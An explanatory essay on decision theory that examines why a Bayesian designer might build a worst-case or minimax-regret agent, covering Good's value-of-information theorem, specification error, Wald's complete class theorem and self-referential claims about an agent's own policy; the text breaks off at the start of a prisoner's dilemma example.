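# Why an agent designer might build agents that do not update as Bayesians

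## What Bayesian updating is, and why a designer would normally want it

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis she takes seriously. These probabilities are her prior. When she observes something, she replaces each one with the probability of that hypothesis given what she observed, and the new probabilities are her posterior. Philosophers usually call this conditionalization, and many philosophers, statisticians and economists treat it as the standard account of how a rational person learns.

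An agent's designer is whoever chooses its beliefs, updating rule or objective before it acts. She will judge the agent by her own beliefs and aims. Dennis (2023) argues in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, a Berkeley dissertation in computer science, that a Bayesian designer may do best by creating a non-Bayesian agent. This is surprising because one would expect a Bayesian designer to build a Bayesian agent, and a short and quite general proof supports that expectation.

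### A worked case

Suppose a designer builds a device that decides each morning whether its owner takes an umbrella. The designer gives rain a probability of 0.3. An available forecast is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry ones. Carrying the umbrella is worth 0.6 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 1 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Pettigrew (2024) tells this stock example without numbers in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*; the figures here are only illustrative.

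Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e*:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

When the forecast is rain, the numerator for rain is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The denominator is the total probability of a rain forecast, including those on dry days, which is 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The posterior probability of rain is therefore 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. After a dry forecast, the same calculation gives 0.06/0.62, a little under 0.10.

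The expected utility of an action is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Under the prior, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 and leaving it has 0.7, so a device with no forecast should leave it. Taking the umbrella is better when the probability of rain is above 0.4.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes after each possible observation. With two forecasts and two actions, there are four policies.

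| Policy | Average payoff if it rains | Average payoff if it stays dry | Expected utility by the prior | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.40 |
| Never take it | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.60 |
| Take it after a rain forecast | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.788 | 0.12 |
| Take it after a dry forecast | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.512 | 0.48 |

A world is a probabilistic description of the unknown facts that bear on the task. Two worlds are enough here, one where rain is certain and one where dry weather is. Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst result across the worlds is best. A designer using maximin would have the device always take the umbrella, since that guarantees 0.6 and every other policy does worse in the rain. Regret, used in the last column, is how much lower a policy scores in a world than the best policy for that world. Following the forecast has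 a regret of 0.12 in the rainy world (0.48 against 0.60) and 0.08 in the dry one. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret across the worlds is smallest. Of these four policies, that is following the forecast.

### Why planning and updating agree

The designer's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior. Write *s* for the state of the weather, *o* for the observation, π(*o*) for the action that policy π lays down after *o*, and *U* for the payoff. Then the expected utility of the policy is

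$$\sum_{o}\sum_{s} P(s,o)\,U(\pi(o),s) \;=\; \sum_{o} P(o)\left[\sum_{s} P(s \mid o)\,U(\pi(o),s)\right]$$

The square bracket is the expected utility of the action π(*o*) under the posterior that Bayes' rule gives after *o*. The action π assigns to an observation appears only in that observation's term, so the designer can maximise the whole sum by maximising each term separately. Since *P*(*o*) is a fixed positive number, this means choosing, for each observation, the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected utility chooses these same actions.

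In the umbrella case, the rain-forecast term is 0.38 × 0.6 = 0.228 with the umbrella and 0.14 without it. The dry-forecast term is 0.372 with the umbrella and 0.56 without it. Adding the larger value of each term, 0.228 and 0.56, gives the 0.788 in the table.

This is mostly a convenience for the designer, but a large one. Two forecasts fit in a short table, but a robot with a camera has more possible observations than anyone could list. The proof lets the robot's designer install a prior, a utility function and one rule instead of such a list.

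Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, gave a version that is even closer to the designer's position. As *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) describes it, someone must choose now the rule by which she will later revise her probabilities, knowing that she will act on the results. Judged by her current probabilities, conditionalization never does worse than any other rule, and for some decisions it does strictly better. A device that responded to a rain forecast by moving to 0.5 instead of 0.63 would still take the umbrella, and its owner would never notice the mistake. But if the umbrella were worth only 0.45, the same device would wrongly leave it at home after a rain forecast, for an expected loss of about 0.03. So a designer has some latitude over her agent's beliefs if she knows exactly which decision it will face, but if she doesn't, she has a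 reason to want Bayes' rule.

*What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) also lists the argument from sure loss among the main ones. Before the forecast, the device that plans to move to 0.5 regards 0.63 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, with the sale void unless the forecast is for rain. It buys the ticket at that price. After a rain forecast it will sell the ticket back for 0.5, losing 0.13. It also accepts a side bet, fair by its prior, that wins it 0.08 if the forecast is for rain and costs it 0.05 otherwise. The device therefore loses 0.05 whatever the forecast and the weather, although it accepted only bets it considered fair.

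Conditionalization also has the best expected score when the payoff is the accuracy of the agent's probabilities rather than money or dry clothes. Greaves and Wallace proved this in 2006 for any measure of accuracy by which an agent, whatever its probabilities, expects them to score best. The Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a probability and the truth, is such a measure.

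### Free information

In 1957, A. J. Ayer asked why it is better to act on a probability based on more evidence than on one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a closely related proof that free information never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility, and raises it if the information has any chance of changing her choice.

As the table shows, ignoring the forecast is itself a policy, so the best policy overall cannot be worse than the best policy that ignores it. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the values of deciding now and deciding later differ only in the order of two operations. Deciding now means adding up each action's value over the observations and then picking the best action, while deciding later means picking the best action for each observation and then adding up the values. A sum of maxima is never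 smaller than the maximum of the sums, so deciding later is never worse. Here the forecast raises the value from 0.70 to 0.788. If it were right only 60% of the time, a rain forecast would raise the probability of rain to 0.39, just short of the point where the umbrella is worth taking, and the forecast would have no value.

Pettigrew warns that true information need not help, because evidence can be true and still misleading. On 14% of days, rain is forecast but the day stays dry, so the owner carries an umbrella for nothing and loses 0.4. On 24% of days, rain is forecast and it does rain, so the umbrella saves 0.6. The average net gain is 0.144 − 0.056 = 0.088 per day. The theorem shows only that the gains outweigh the losses on average, according to the agent's own prior.

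Others proved it before Good. Ramsey did so in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note from the 1920s that was published decades after his death. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces a forerunner of the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and L. J. Savage had a version in 1954.

The theorem gives a designer a reason to delegate to the agent. She chooses the agent's rule before the evidence comes in, and the agent will know more when it acts than she knows when she builds it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) interprets the theorem this way, as the claim that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself.

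### What the proof takes for granted

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" without its presuppositions, and that seems right. The proof about policies similarly depends on assumptions, most of which are easy to miss because they are implicit in the notation.

- The designer and the agent share a prior and a utility function. There is one *P* and one *U* in the formula, and both are hers. If the agent maximises something else, the algebra gives her no reason to like what it does with its posterior.
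- She can write the prior down, and it covers the truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the second half of this realizability: the environment that actually produces the observations has at least some probability in the prior. The algebra goes through without it, but then "best by the prior" may be a poor guide to what will happen.
- The goal is expected utility under a single prior. A worst case is not a sum over observations, so it does not split into terms that one can maximise separately. Under maximin the umbrella device ignores its forecast completely.
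- The payoff depends on the policy only through the action taken, and making the observation leaves the state alone. Skyrms has a nice violation from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and when Abbott asks whether he is sure that it is, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check.
- The agent remembers the observation, and still follows its rule, when the time comes to act. A device that loses the forecast on the way to the door has to do the same thing in both cases, and is back at 0.70.
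- Nobody reacts to how the agent updates. If someone can foresee its responses and adjusts to them, the action planned for one observation can change the payoff after another, and the terms of the sum are no longer separate.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) includes "countably additive proper priors" among the conditions of Good's theorem. This means roughly that the probabilities must sum to one even over an infinite list of possibilities.

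One apparent exception, unlike the real ones, is better described as a misuse of Bayes' rule than as a failure of it. Pettigrew imagines a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask its owner about the colour, he answers "rose or teal" when it is either rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You may then take a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before you ask, the gamble has an expected value of −1/3. But either answer, taken at face value, raises the probability of teal to one half, and the gamble then looks worth taking. Anyone who asks and conditions on the literal content of the answer will therefore always accept a bet that, before asking, she thinks she should refuse.

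The remedy is to condition on having received that answer. "Teal or ochre" comes only when the handkerchief is ochre, so a listener who knows how the answers come about will refuse the gamble after hearing it, and asking becomes worth 1/3 to her. Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2017 that conditioning this way is the best plan in general. The proof already does this, because the *o* in the formula above stands for the event that the agent makes the observation. Philosophers still dispute whether a real agent can always tell which observation it has made.

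### Three things people mean by "non-Bayesian"

An agent can depart from Bayesian updating in largely unrelated ways, and an argument for one departure may not support the others.

An agent may use a rule other than Bayes' rule, like a device that raises a probability from 0.3 to 0.5 when Bayes' rule gives 0.63. Demski and Garrabrant think any agent much smaller than the world it belongs to must depart from Bayes' rule in some way, because it cannot hold even one fully correct hypothesis about that world in its memory.

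The device may also apply Bayes' rule correctly to a prior that its designer knows is wrong. Suppose she believes that rain has probability 0.3 but installs a prior of 0.9. After a dry forecast, the device still gives rain a probability of 0.69, so it takes the umbrella every day, and she expects it to earn 0.6. The maximin device also takes the umbrella every day, so an observer could not tell the two apart by their behavior. Dennis's argument for worst-case agents fits this category most closely, because it depends on cases where every simple prior the designer could write down is wrong in some way that matters.

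Finally, an agent may update correctly and then follow a plan that is no longer best by its posterior. It hears the rain forecast, puts rain at 0.63, and leaves the umbrella at home because it decided to the night before. Decision theorists call a policy updateless when the agent chooses it as best by the prior and keeps to it after the evidence arrives. While the conditions above hold, the best plan already picks the action that is best by the posterior, so the agent gains nothing by keeping to a plan that picks a different one. Doing so can help only if one of the conditions fails, and the usual example is an agent whose choices someone else can predict.

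## When a Bayesian designer is better served by a worst-case agent

The proof in favour of Bayes' rule assumes that the designer can write her prior down. The umbrella device needed only a few numbers. A robot that picks objects out of bins in a warehouse would need a probability for every way the objects might lie, including on top of one another, and its designer could not list them all. Dennis thinks stating the problem is becoming the hard part of building AI systems, because computers are getting good at solving any problem that someone can state exactly. He therefore assumes unlimited computing power and asks which problem the designer should write down, given that a machine will solve it perfectly.

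### The designer's problem

Dennis calls this a specification design problem and builds it from six parts:

- the actions *A* open to the agent
- the unknown parameters Θ, meaning the facts that affect how well an action turns out
- the utility function *U*, which is the designer's own
- the true distribution *w* over those parameters, which the designer knows and the solver does not
- the specifications *X* that she is able to write
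- the solver, which turns any specification into a policy

In this simple version, the agent observes nothing before it acts, so a policy is either a single action or a random mixture of actions. An action can still be elaborate, such as a complete plan for a game of chess.

The designer picks the specification *P* from *X* whose solution has the highest expected utility under *w*. The specification error is what she loses by having the solver work on *P* and not on the true problem:

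$$SE(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim w}[U(\pi^{*},\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim w}[U(\pi^{P},\theta)]$$

Here π\* is the best policy for the true distribution and π^P is the policy the solver returns.

The most sensible reading is that *w* stands for what the designer believes and *X* for what she can write down. This explains how she can know the true distribution and still be unable to give it to the agent. A chess coach, for example, knows a lot about how club players go wrong but can't list the probability of each of their moves. The reading also explains why the designer counts as a Bayesian, since she judges each specification by its expected utility under her own beliefs. But if she can't write *w* down, she can't calculate that expectation either and has to estimate it by judgment.

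Dennis wants the definition partly to settle arguments about how to specify a planner. Some engineers give the planner exact probabilities for what each action leads to, while others give it a range of probabilities and have it guard against the worst of them. He complains that the two camps have had no agreed standard for judging which specification is better. He uses the designer's utility as the standard and leaves out everyone else the system affects, which he says is only to simplify.

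The idea that a designer might benefit from giving an agent something other than her own view of the problem is older. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues defined an optimal reward function as the one that leads an agent to the most success by an outside measure, in their case evolutionary success. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis added the agent's designer, and argued that the agent can perform better by her goals if she chooses its internal rewards well. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) is Sorg's dissertation on this subject.

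Suppose an agent can plan only three steps ahead and the food is five steps away. If the only reward is for eating, every plan looks equally worthless. A small reward for getting closer leads the agent to the food, even though the designer doesn't care about closeness. Such extra rewards can also backfire. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell mention agents that become fixated on a noisy television screen, which can happen when the designer rewards novelty.

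Dennis presents his problem as a generalisation of this work, from choosing a reward function to choosing the agent's model of its environment and its decision rule. But Sorg and his colleagues had a limited agent in mind, whereas Dennis assumes a perfect solver and a limited designer.

### False statements and omissions

A specification makes claims, each of which gives a value to some feature of the true distribution, such as the average speed of a car. Some of the claims may be false, and many true ones will be missing. To separate the two kinds of damage, Dennis imagines a corrected specification, which covers the same features as *P* but gives each one its true value. If π^⊥ is the solver's policy for the corrected specification, the specification error splits into two parts:

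$$SE(P) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[U(\pi^{*})]-\mathbb{E}[U(\pi^{\perp})]\Big) + \Big(\mathbb{E}[U(\pi^{\perp})]-\mathbb{E}[U(\pi^{P})]\Big)$$

The left bracket is the error from what the designer left out (underspecification), and the right bracket is the error from what she got wrong (misspecification).

Leaving information out of a problem does not always lead to a worse decision. In one of Dennis's examples, nearly every number is missing and the underspecification error is still zero. Your brakes fail as you drive down a hill with a cliff at the bottom. The car is going slowly but picking up speed, and the only ways to stop are to steer into a wall 200 metres ahead or another 800 metres ahead. You don't know the car's speed, what safety systems it has, or how badly you would be hurt. The first wall is still the better choice, because the car will be going faster at the second and either wall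 is better than the cliff.

A false claim about the car's speed would do no harm here, but a false claim that the car will stop by itself before the cliff would be fatal. Leaving out whether the brakes work would also be harmful, because no single policy is good both with and without working brakes.

A designer can't use the usual value of information to decide how much adding a fact is worth, because it requires a prior, which she has yet to write. Dennis instead measures how much her utility rises, in the true world, when she adds the fact. His example is a quiz of two true-or-false questions, on which the solver guesses at random unless she has given it the answer. If the solver gets 10 points for answering at least one question correctly, the first answer she adds raises the expected score from 7.5 to 10, and the second adds nothing. If it gets 10 points only for answering both correctly,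 the first answer raises the expected score from 2.5 to 5, and the second from 5 to 10. So she can't value each fact separately and then add the most valuable ones.

Under these definitions, a false statement can help. Suppose a solver must decide whether to send a truck over a bridge, and it assumes that trucks weigh 6 tons unless told otherwise. The designer forgot to say that this truck weighs 12 tons. She also wrote that the bridge holds 5 tons, when it actually holds 10. The solver therefore keeps the truck off the bridge, which is the right decision. If someone corrected only the bridge's limit, the solver would send the truck across and the bridge would collapse. The misspecification error is negative and exactly cancels the underspecification error. This matters for worst-case specifications because they claim that the world is as bad for the agent as it could be. That claim is nearly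 always false, but the designer may still want the agent to act as if it were true.

### Which mistakes are expensive

In a game that Dennis calls "guess the bit", the agent earns 1 for naming a hidden bit correctly and 0 otherwise. "Pay to guess the bit" adds a safe action that earns 0.9 whatever the bit is. Suppose the bit is 1 with probability 0.55, but the designer specifies 0.45. In the plain game, the agent names 0 and earns 0.45 on average when it could have earned 0.55, so the misspecification error is 0.10. With the safe action available, the agent takes it under either probability, so the error is 0.

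Dennis explains the difference geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs when the bit is 1 and when the bit is 0. In the plain game, the policies form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A prior is a direction, and the best policy for that prior is the point furthest in that direction. On a straight line, a slight turn in direction can move the best point from one end to the other. The safe action adds a corner at (0.9, 0.9), and the direction has to turn a long way from there before another point becomes best.

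In the plain game, a small change in belief can change the agent's action completely, but the resulting loss is limited, so his claim that it can "dramatically reduce performance" is too strong. If the designer misstates the probability by *d*, the expected payoff of each action changes by at most *d*. The action the agent picks can therefore look better than it is by at most *d*, and the best action can look worse than it is by at most *d*, so the loss is never more than 2*d*. Here *d* is 0.10, so the limit is 0.20, and the actual loss is 0.10.

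Large mistakes are a different matter. With the true probability still at 0.55, the losses are:

| Probability written down | Loss in "guess the bit" | Loss in "pay to guess the bit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The safe action protects the designer against small mistakes but makes large ones more harmful. If she writes 0.95, the agent gives up the safe 0.9 for a guess that is right only 55% of the time. In the plain game, which has no safe action, the same mistake does no harm because the agent still guesses the more likely bit.

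Small errors in a prior can also add up to serious damage over a long task such as a chess game. If an agent's model of its opponent misplaces 1% of the probability at each of 40 moves, it can misplace up to about a third of the probability over complete games (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33).

### Why writing more can hurt

Dennis simulates a case where lengthening a specification past a certain point makes it worse. The task consists of many separate rounds of "pay to guess the bit". The prize for a correct guess and the safe payoff vary between rounds, and the solver knows them all. The designer can specify the probability of as many of the bits as she likes, but each number she writes contains random noise. The solver assumes even odds for any bits she leaves out.

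In two hypothetical rounds, a correct guess earns 1, the safe action earns 0.6, and any probability the designer writes down is off by 0.2 in one direction or the other. In the first round the true probability is 0.95. If she leaves it out, the solver takes the safe 0.6. If she writes it down as 0.75, or as 1 because a probability can't go higher, the solver guesses and earns 0.95 on average, a gain of 0.35. In the second round the true probability is 0.5, so the safe action is best. If she writes down 0.3 or 0.7, the solver guesses and earns 0.5 on average, a loss of 0.1 compared with leaving the probability out.

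A sensible designer begins with rounds like the one at 0.95. As she continues, the underspecification error falls more and more slowly while the misspecification error grows. In Dennis's simulation, the total error is lowest when she has left some of the probabilities out. He compares this to the trade-off in statistics between a model too simple to fit the data and one so flexible that it fits the noise, but adds that the curves may not be as tidy in every problem.

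This doesn't violate Good's theorem about free information, because the solver takes each number literally, like the person who takes the handkerchief owner's answer at face value. A solver with a model of how the noise arose would treat "0.7" as a report from an unreliable source and could ignore it where it wasn't worth acting on. The designer could also correct for the noise herself by moving each number towards even odds before writing it. So the result applies to designers who can't make this correction or don't realise they should.

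### The argument for a worst-case agent

Dennis's main argument puts these ideas together. Its steps are roughly these:

1. The designer chooses among the specifications she can actually write, and wants the one whose solution does best in the true world.
2. Every prior short enough for her to write is wrong in some way that matters to what the agent does.
3. The policy with the best worst case does nearly as well in the true world as any policy could.
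4. She therefore does better to ask for the best worst case than to supply any prior she could write, and the agent she builds is not a Bayesian one.

Dennis uses chess as an example. Any simple model of the opponent plays imperfect chess, so an agent that prepares for the model can get by with imperfect chess too. If the model captures every undefended piece it sees, for example, the agent may learn to leave pieces undefended as bait, and then lose to a person who doesn't take them. An agent that prepares for the worst possible opponent can't rely on such tricks. Dennis says that the best policy against that opponent will work well against any chess player. A designer can ask for this policy in one line, while an accurate account of how people play chess would be enormous.

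He describes a specification of this kind as "practically unavoidable" in such cases, but his only support for this is the example. He does not prove a lower bound on the length of an adequate prior. To do so, he would have to fix a language for writing priors and then show that every prior below some length serves the designer worse than the worst-case specification does. Without such a proof, an adequate short prior might still exist.

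For chess, one obvious prior is "the opponent plays perfectly." It is complete, because the rules of chess determine what perfect play is and Dennis has assumed that computing is free. It is also about as short as the worst-case request. His remark that a simple model won't play perfect chess is fair for models that anyone could run today, but wrong if computing is free.

However, this prior is seriously flawed because it gives probability zero to every blunder. After the opponent blunders, Bayes' rule doesn't define a posterior, and every continuation is equally good under the prior because the situation had no chance of arising. The agent could reply to a blunder by giving away its queen. The worst-case agent avoids this because the opponents it must prepare for include one who blunders once and then plays perfectly.

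A better candidate is a prior that gives some weight to every program up to a certain length that could play the opponent's moves, and more to shorter ones. It is short to state and leaves out very few opponents. The designer might also point the agent to a database of recorded games. Dennis himself counts data as part of a specification, and pointing to a database is much easier than describing its contents. I know of no result that settles how agents built in these ways would compare with a worst-case agent against human players. The claim that every short prior is wrong where it matters is plausible for crude models of the opponent but unproven for the rest.

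The claim that worst-case play does well in the true world also needs qualifying. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, nobody can guarantee better than a draw, so a policy that draws every game has the best possible worst case. Its designer would probably still be disappointed that it did not beat beginners.

The designer can improve the agent's play by requiring it to find the best worst case again from each position it reaches. If its opponent then made a blunder that guaranteed the agent a win, the agent would have to win. But without some belief about how beginners play, it would still have no reason to prefer a complicated drawn position, where a beginner is likely to go wrong, to one that offers no chance of winning.

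The first step also tacitly assumes that the solver takes whatever it receives literally. Dennis mentions work in which an agent treats what the designer wrote as evidence of what she meant. Such an agent could recognize that an opponent model is crude and hedge accordingly, while remaining a Bayesian. However, it would need a prior over designers and their mistakes, and someone would have to write that prior too.

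### Whether some prior would do as well

A more general objection rests on a theorem by Abraham Wald, the statistician whom Dennis credits with the maximin principle. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. Wald's complete class theorem implies that, under standard conditions, every undominated policy is either optimal for some prior or a limit of such policies. If there are finitely many possible actions and worlds, at least one maximin policy is undominated. That policy is therefore optimal for some prior, so it seems that the designer could have given her agent that prior and kept it Bayesian.

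The geometric picture shows why this is true in the finite case. The points for all the policies, including random mixtures, form a solid shape with flat sides and no dents. An undominated policy lies on the part of the surface that faces towards higher payoffs, so a flat sheet can rest against the shape there, facing in a direction with no negative components. Scaling those components to add up to one gives a prior, and no policy has a higher expected payoff under that prior than the undominated one.

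But the theorem guarantees only that the policy is one of the best for the prior, and there may be many others. In rock-paper-scissors, score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the agent is certain that its opponent's moves are uniformly random, every policy has an expected score of 0. This prior is as short as a prior can be, yet an agent that holds it may play rock every time and lose almost every round to an opponent who notices.

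A maximin agent has to play each move in rock, paper, scissors a third of the time. If it plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, its expected score is *p* − *s* against rock, *s* − *r* against paper and *r* − *p* against scissors. These add up to zero, so the lowest is negative unless all three are zero, which happens only if *r*, *p* and *s* are equal. Dennis observes that in "guess the bit", by contrast, a Bayesian agent that believes the odds are even can always name the same bit and still be optimal by its own beliefs.

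Telling the agent to choose uniformly at random whenever it is indifferent works perfectly in rock-paper-scissors, but it fails when the payoffs are uneven. Dennis has a biased version of the bit game in which correctly naming a 0 earns 2 and correctly naming a 1 earns 1. The maximin policy names 0 a third of the time and averages 2/3 whichever the bit is. The prior that supports this policy gives 0 a probability of 1/3. Under that prior every policy averages 2/3, so the agent is indifferent. If it breaks the tie with a fair coin, it averages only 1/2 when the bit is 1. To get the right behavior, the designer would have to specify the right mixture along with the prior, which is almost the same as writing down the policy herself.

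She could also describe the prior without listing it, as whichever prior makes the agent's best achievable expected utility as low as possible. With unlimited computing power, the agent could work out the prior from this description alone. In finite problems, the maximin policy is always among the best policies for this prior, so an agent that used the prior and broke ties by choosing the policy with the best worst case would behave just like a maximin agent. Whether to call it Bayesian is partly a matter of definition. It would maximise expected utility under a single prior, but its designer would have derived that prior from the payoffs, and it need not resemble her beliefs about the world.

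Wald's theorem weakens Dennis's argument less than it first seems to, because the theorem guarantees that a supporting prior exists, while his argument is about what the designer can write and what the solver will do with it. The theorem does undermine a stronger reading of the argument, in which the worst-case agent behaves in a way that no Bayesian could.

### When the worst case is hopeless

Worst-case specifications go badly wrong when nothing the agent does can help in the worst world. If the obstacles in a maze may seal off the exit completely, every policy fails in the worst maze. All policies then tie, and the maximin agent has no reason to learn to walk. Dennis gives an even starker case with two policies and two worlds:

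| Policy | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin picks A, giving up a possible 100 to avoid losing 1. Dennis uses regret instead for this reason. A policy's regret is small in a hopeless world, because no other policy does much better there. In world 2, B's regret is only the 1 point by which A beats it, so minimax regret picks B.

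He also proves a more general result. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of payoffs among successes or among failures. Suppose also that some policy succeeds in every world where success is possible. Then minimax regret chooses such a policy, because its payoff always falls short of the best possible by less than the gap, while a policy that fails in a world where it could have succeeded falls short there by at least the gap.

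To show that expected utility has no such property, Dennis describes a case with five worlds. One policy earns 75 in all of them, which counts as a success. Each of five other policies fails with 0 in a different world and earns 100 in the other four. If all the worlds are equally likely, each risky policy averages 80 and beats the reliable one. Under any prior, at least one of the risky policies averages 80 or more. The largest regret is 25 for the reliable policy and 100 for each of the others, so minimax regret picks the reliable one.

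The example is less convincing if the agent can randomise. If it chooses among the five risky policies with equal probability, it averages 80 in every world. This mixture dominates the reliable policy, which is why no prior supports the reliable policy, as expected from Wald's theorem. The mixture also has lower regret, at 20 in each world, so a minimax-regret agent that could randomise would not pick the reliable policy either. Dennis's theorem holds only in a technical sense, because an average of 80 falls in the range he labels a success, even though the agent fails outright one time in five.

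A designer who still prefers the steady 75 must think a failure deserves a score below 0, and she can change the utility function to reflect that. If she scores a failure below −25, each risky policy averages less than 75 when the worlds are equally likely, and a Bayesian agent with that prior will choose the reliable policy.

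## Claims about the agent's own policy, and two ways to read them

A designer can treat a worst-case rule either as a replacement for Bayesian reasoning or as something for a Bayesian agent to believe. Asking for the policy with the best worst case is close to telling the agent that "the world is one of the worst for your policy." An agent that believed this would become cautious just by maximising expected utility. Dennis calls such a statement a self-referential claim, one about how the agent's own policy will perform in the world. Other examples are "you will fail to fix the engine" and "you are unlikely to make money on the stock market."

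He defines a claim of this kind by the cases in which it is true. If Π is the set of policies and *W* the set of worlds, the claim is a set *F* of pairs (π, *w*). In the game "guess the bit", the agent gets a payoff of 1 for correctly naming a hidden bit. Suppose there are two worlds, one for each value of the bit, and three policies: name 0, name 1, or toss a fair coin. "The world is one of the worst for your policy" is true of four of the six pairs. Two are the pairs in which the agent always names the wrong bit. The other two pair the coin with each world, because its average payoff is 1/2 in both, so they tie for worst. The claim "the bit is 1" isn't self-referential, because it is true of the same world whatever the policy.

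### Why the agent has to work it out for itself

A standard Bayesian agent holds probabilities over worlds, and its beliefs about its own success follow from those probabilities and its policy. If the designer tells the agent that gravity accelerates falling objects at between 9 and 10 metres per second per second, it can discard every world where this is false. It can't do the same with "you will lose money on the stock market," because the worlds where that is true depend on how the agent invests, which it has not decided yet.

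She could try to explain why the agent will lose, but if she shows that one scheme fails, it moves on to another. She can't truthfully say that nobody can beat the market, since some traders do so consistently. She really believes that a trader with this agent's knowledge can't beat the market, which is again a claim about the agent.

Dennis explains that a standard agent can reason from its model to a conclusion, but not backwards. If its model implies that a repair will work, it concludes that the repair will work. An agent that could accept a self-referential claim could also reason in the other direction. If it accepted that the repair won't work, despite what its model implies, it could conclude that the model is wrong somewhere, before trying the repair and without knowing where the mistake is.

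He hopes designers could use this to make AI systems doubt themselves when they should. A designer might specify that the agent is unlikely to be right when it ignores a direct command, or that it has probably picked the wrong goal if its training left the goal ambiguous. He does not present these as full solutions, because someone would still have to build a system that acts well on such a belief.

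### How policy and world become correlated

If you toss two coins separately, seeing how one landed doesn't help you predict the other. But if someone truthfully tells you that they landed on different faces, you can see heads on one and know that the other is tails. Neither coin influenced the other, and nothing influenced both. Whether they match depends on both coins. In causal inference, a variable with two or more causes is called a collider, and learning its value can make its causes informative about each other.

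In Dennis's account, a self-referential claim is about a collider, because how well a policy does is an effect of both the policy and the world. Suppose an onlooker thinks the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and gives each of the three policies a probability of 1/3. If the onlooker then accepts that the world is one of the worst for the agent's policy, two of the six pairs of policy and bit value drop out, and the other four each have probability 1/4.

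| Policy | Bit 0, before | Bit 1, before | Bit 0, after | Bit 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Name 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 overall. But if the onlooker now learns that the agent names 0, the bit must be 1. If the agent tosses the coin, the probability of each value stays at 1/2.

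So far this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The agent itself is in a stranger position because it is choosing the policy, whereas the onlooker only learns about it. Dennis therefore gives the agent a separate set of probabilities for each policy it might choose, written *P*(*w* | π). It then picks the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{w} P(w\mid\pi)\,U(\pi,w)$$

where *U*(π, *w*) is the expected payoff of policy π in world *w*. In a standard agent, *P*(*w* | π) is the same for every policy, and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

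### Two readings of the same claim

Suppose you are draining the fuel tank of a broken-down car, and a passer-by tells you that you won't fix it. She may say this because she can see that there is no water in the fuel, which gives you no reason to think that a new spark plug would fail too. Your sister may say the same thing because she has watched you fail at repairs for years, and she would say it again if you tried changing the spark plug instead. Both predict that you will fail, but their predictions differ in what they imply about your other options.

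Under the agent-referential reading, which is closer to the sister's meaning, the claim holds of whatever policy the agent considers. Let **1**[(π, *w*) ∈ *F*] be 1 if the claim is true of that pair and 0 if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P_A(w\mid\pi)=\frac{P(w\mid\pi)\,\mathbf 1[(\pi,w)\in F]}{\sum_{w'}P(w'\mid\pi)\,\mathbf 1[(\pi,w')\in F]}$$

For each policy, the agent discards the worlds where the claim would be false of that policy and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

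The strategy-referential reading is closer to the passer-by's meaning. Here the claim holds only of the policy the agent in fact chooses, which we can call π̂:

$$P_S(w\mid\pi)=\frac{P(w\mid\pi)\,\mathbf 1[(\hat\pi,w)\in F]}{\sum_{w'}P(w'\mid\pi)\,\mathbf 1[(\hat\pi,w')\in F]}$$

The agent now discards the same worlds whichever policy it is considering. But this is circular, since the agent needs to know π̂ to update and needs the updated probabilities to choose π̂. The choice of π̂ is consistent only if π̂ is still the best policy after the update. Dennis proves that a consistent pair of belief and policy exists for a broad class of claims.

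When π is the policy the agent actually chooses, the two formulas are identical, so you can't tell which reading is correct by watching what the agent does and what happens to it.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The readings can still lead to opposite choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Dennis uses these payoffs for the agent:

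| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

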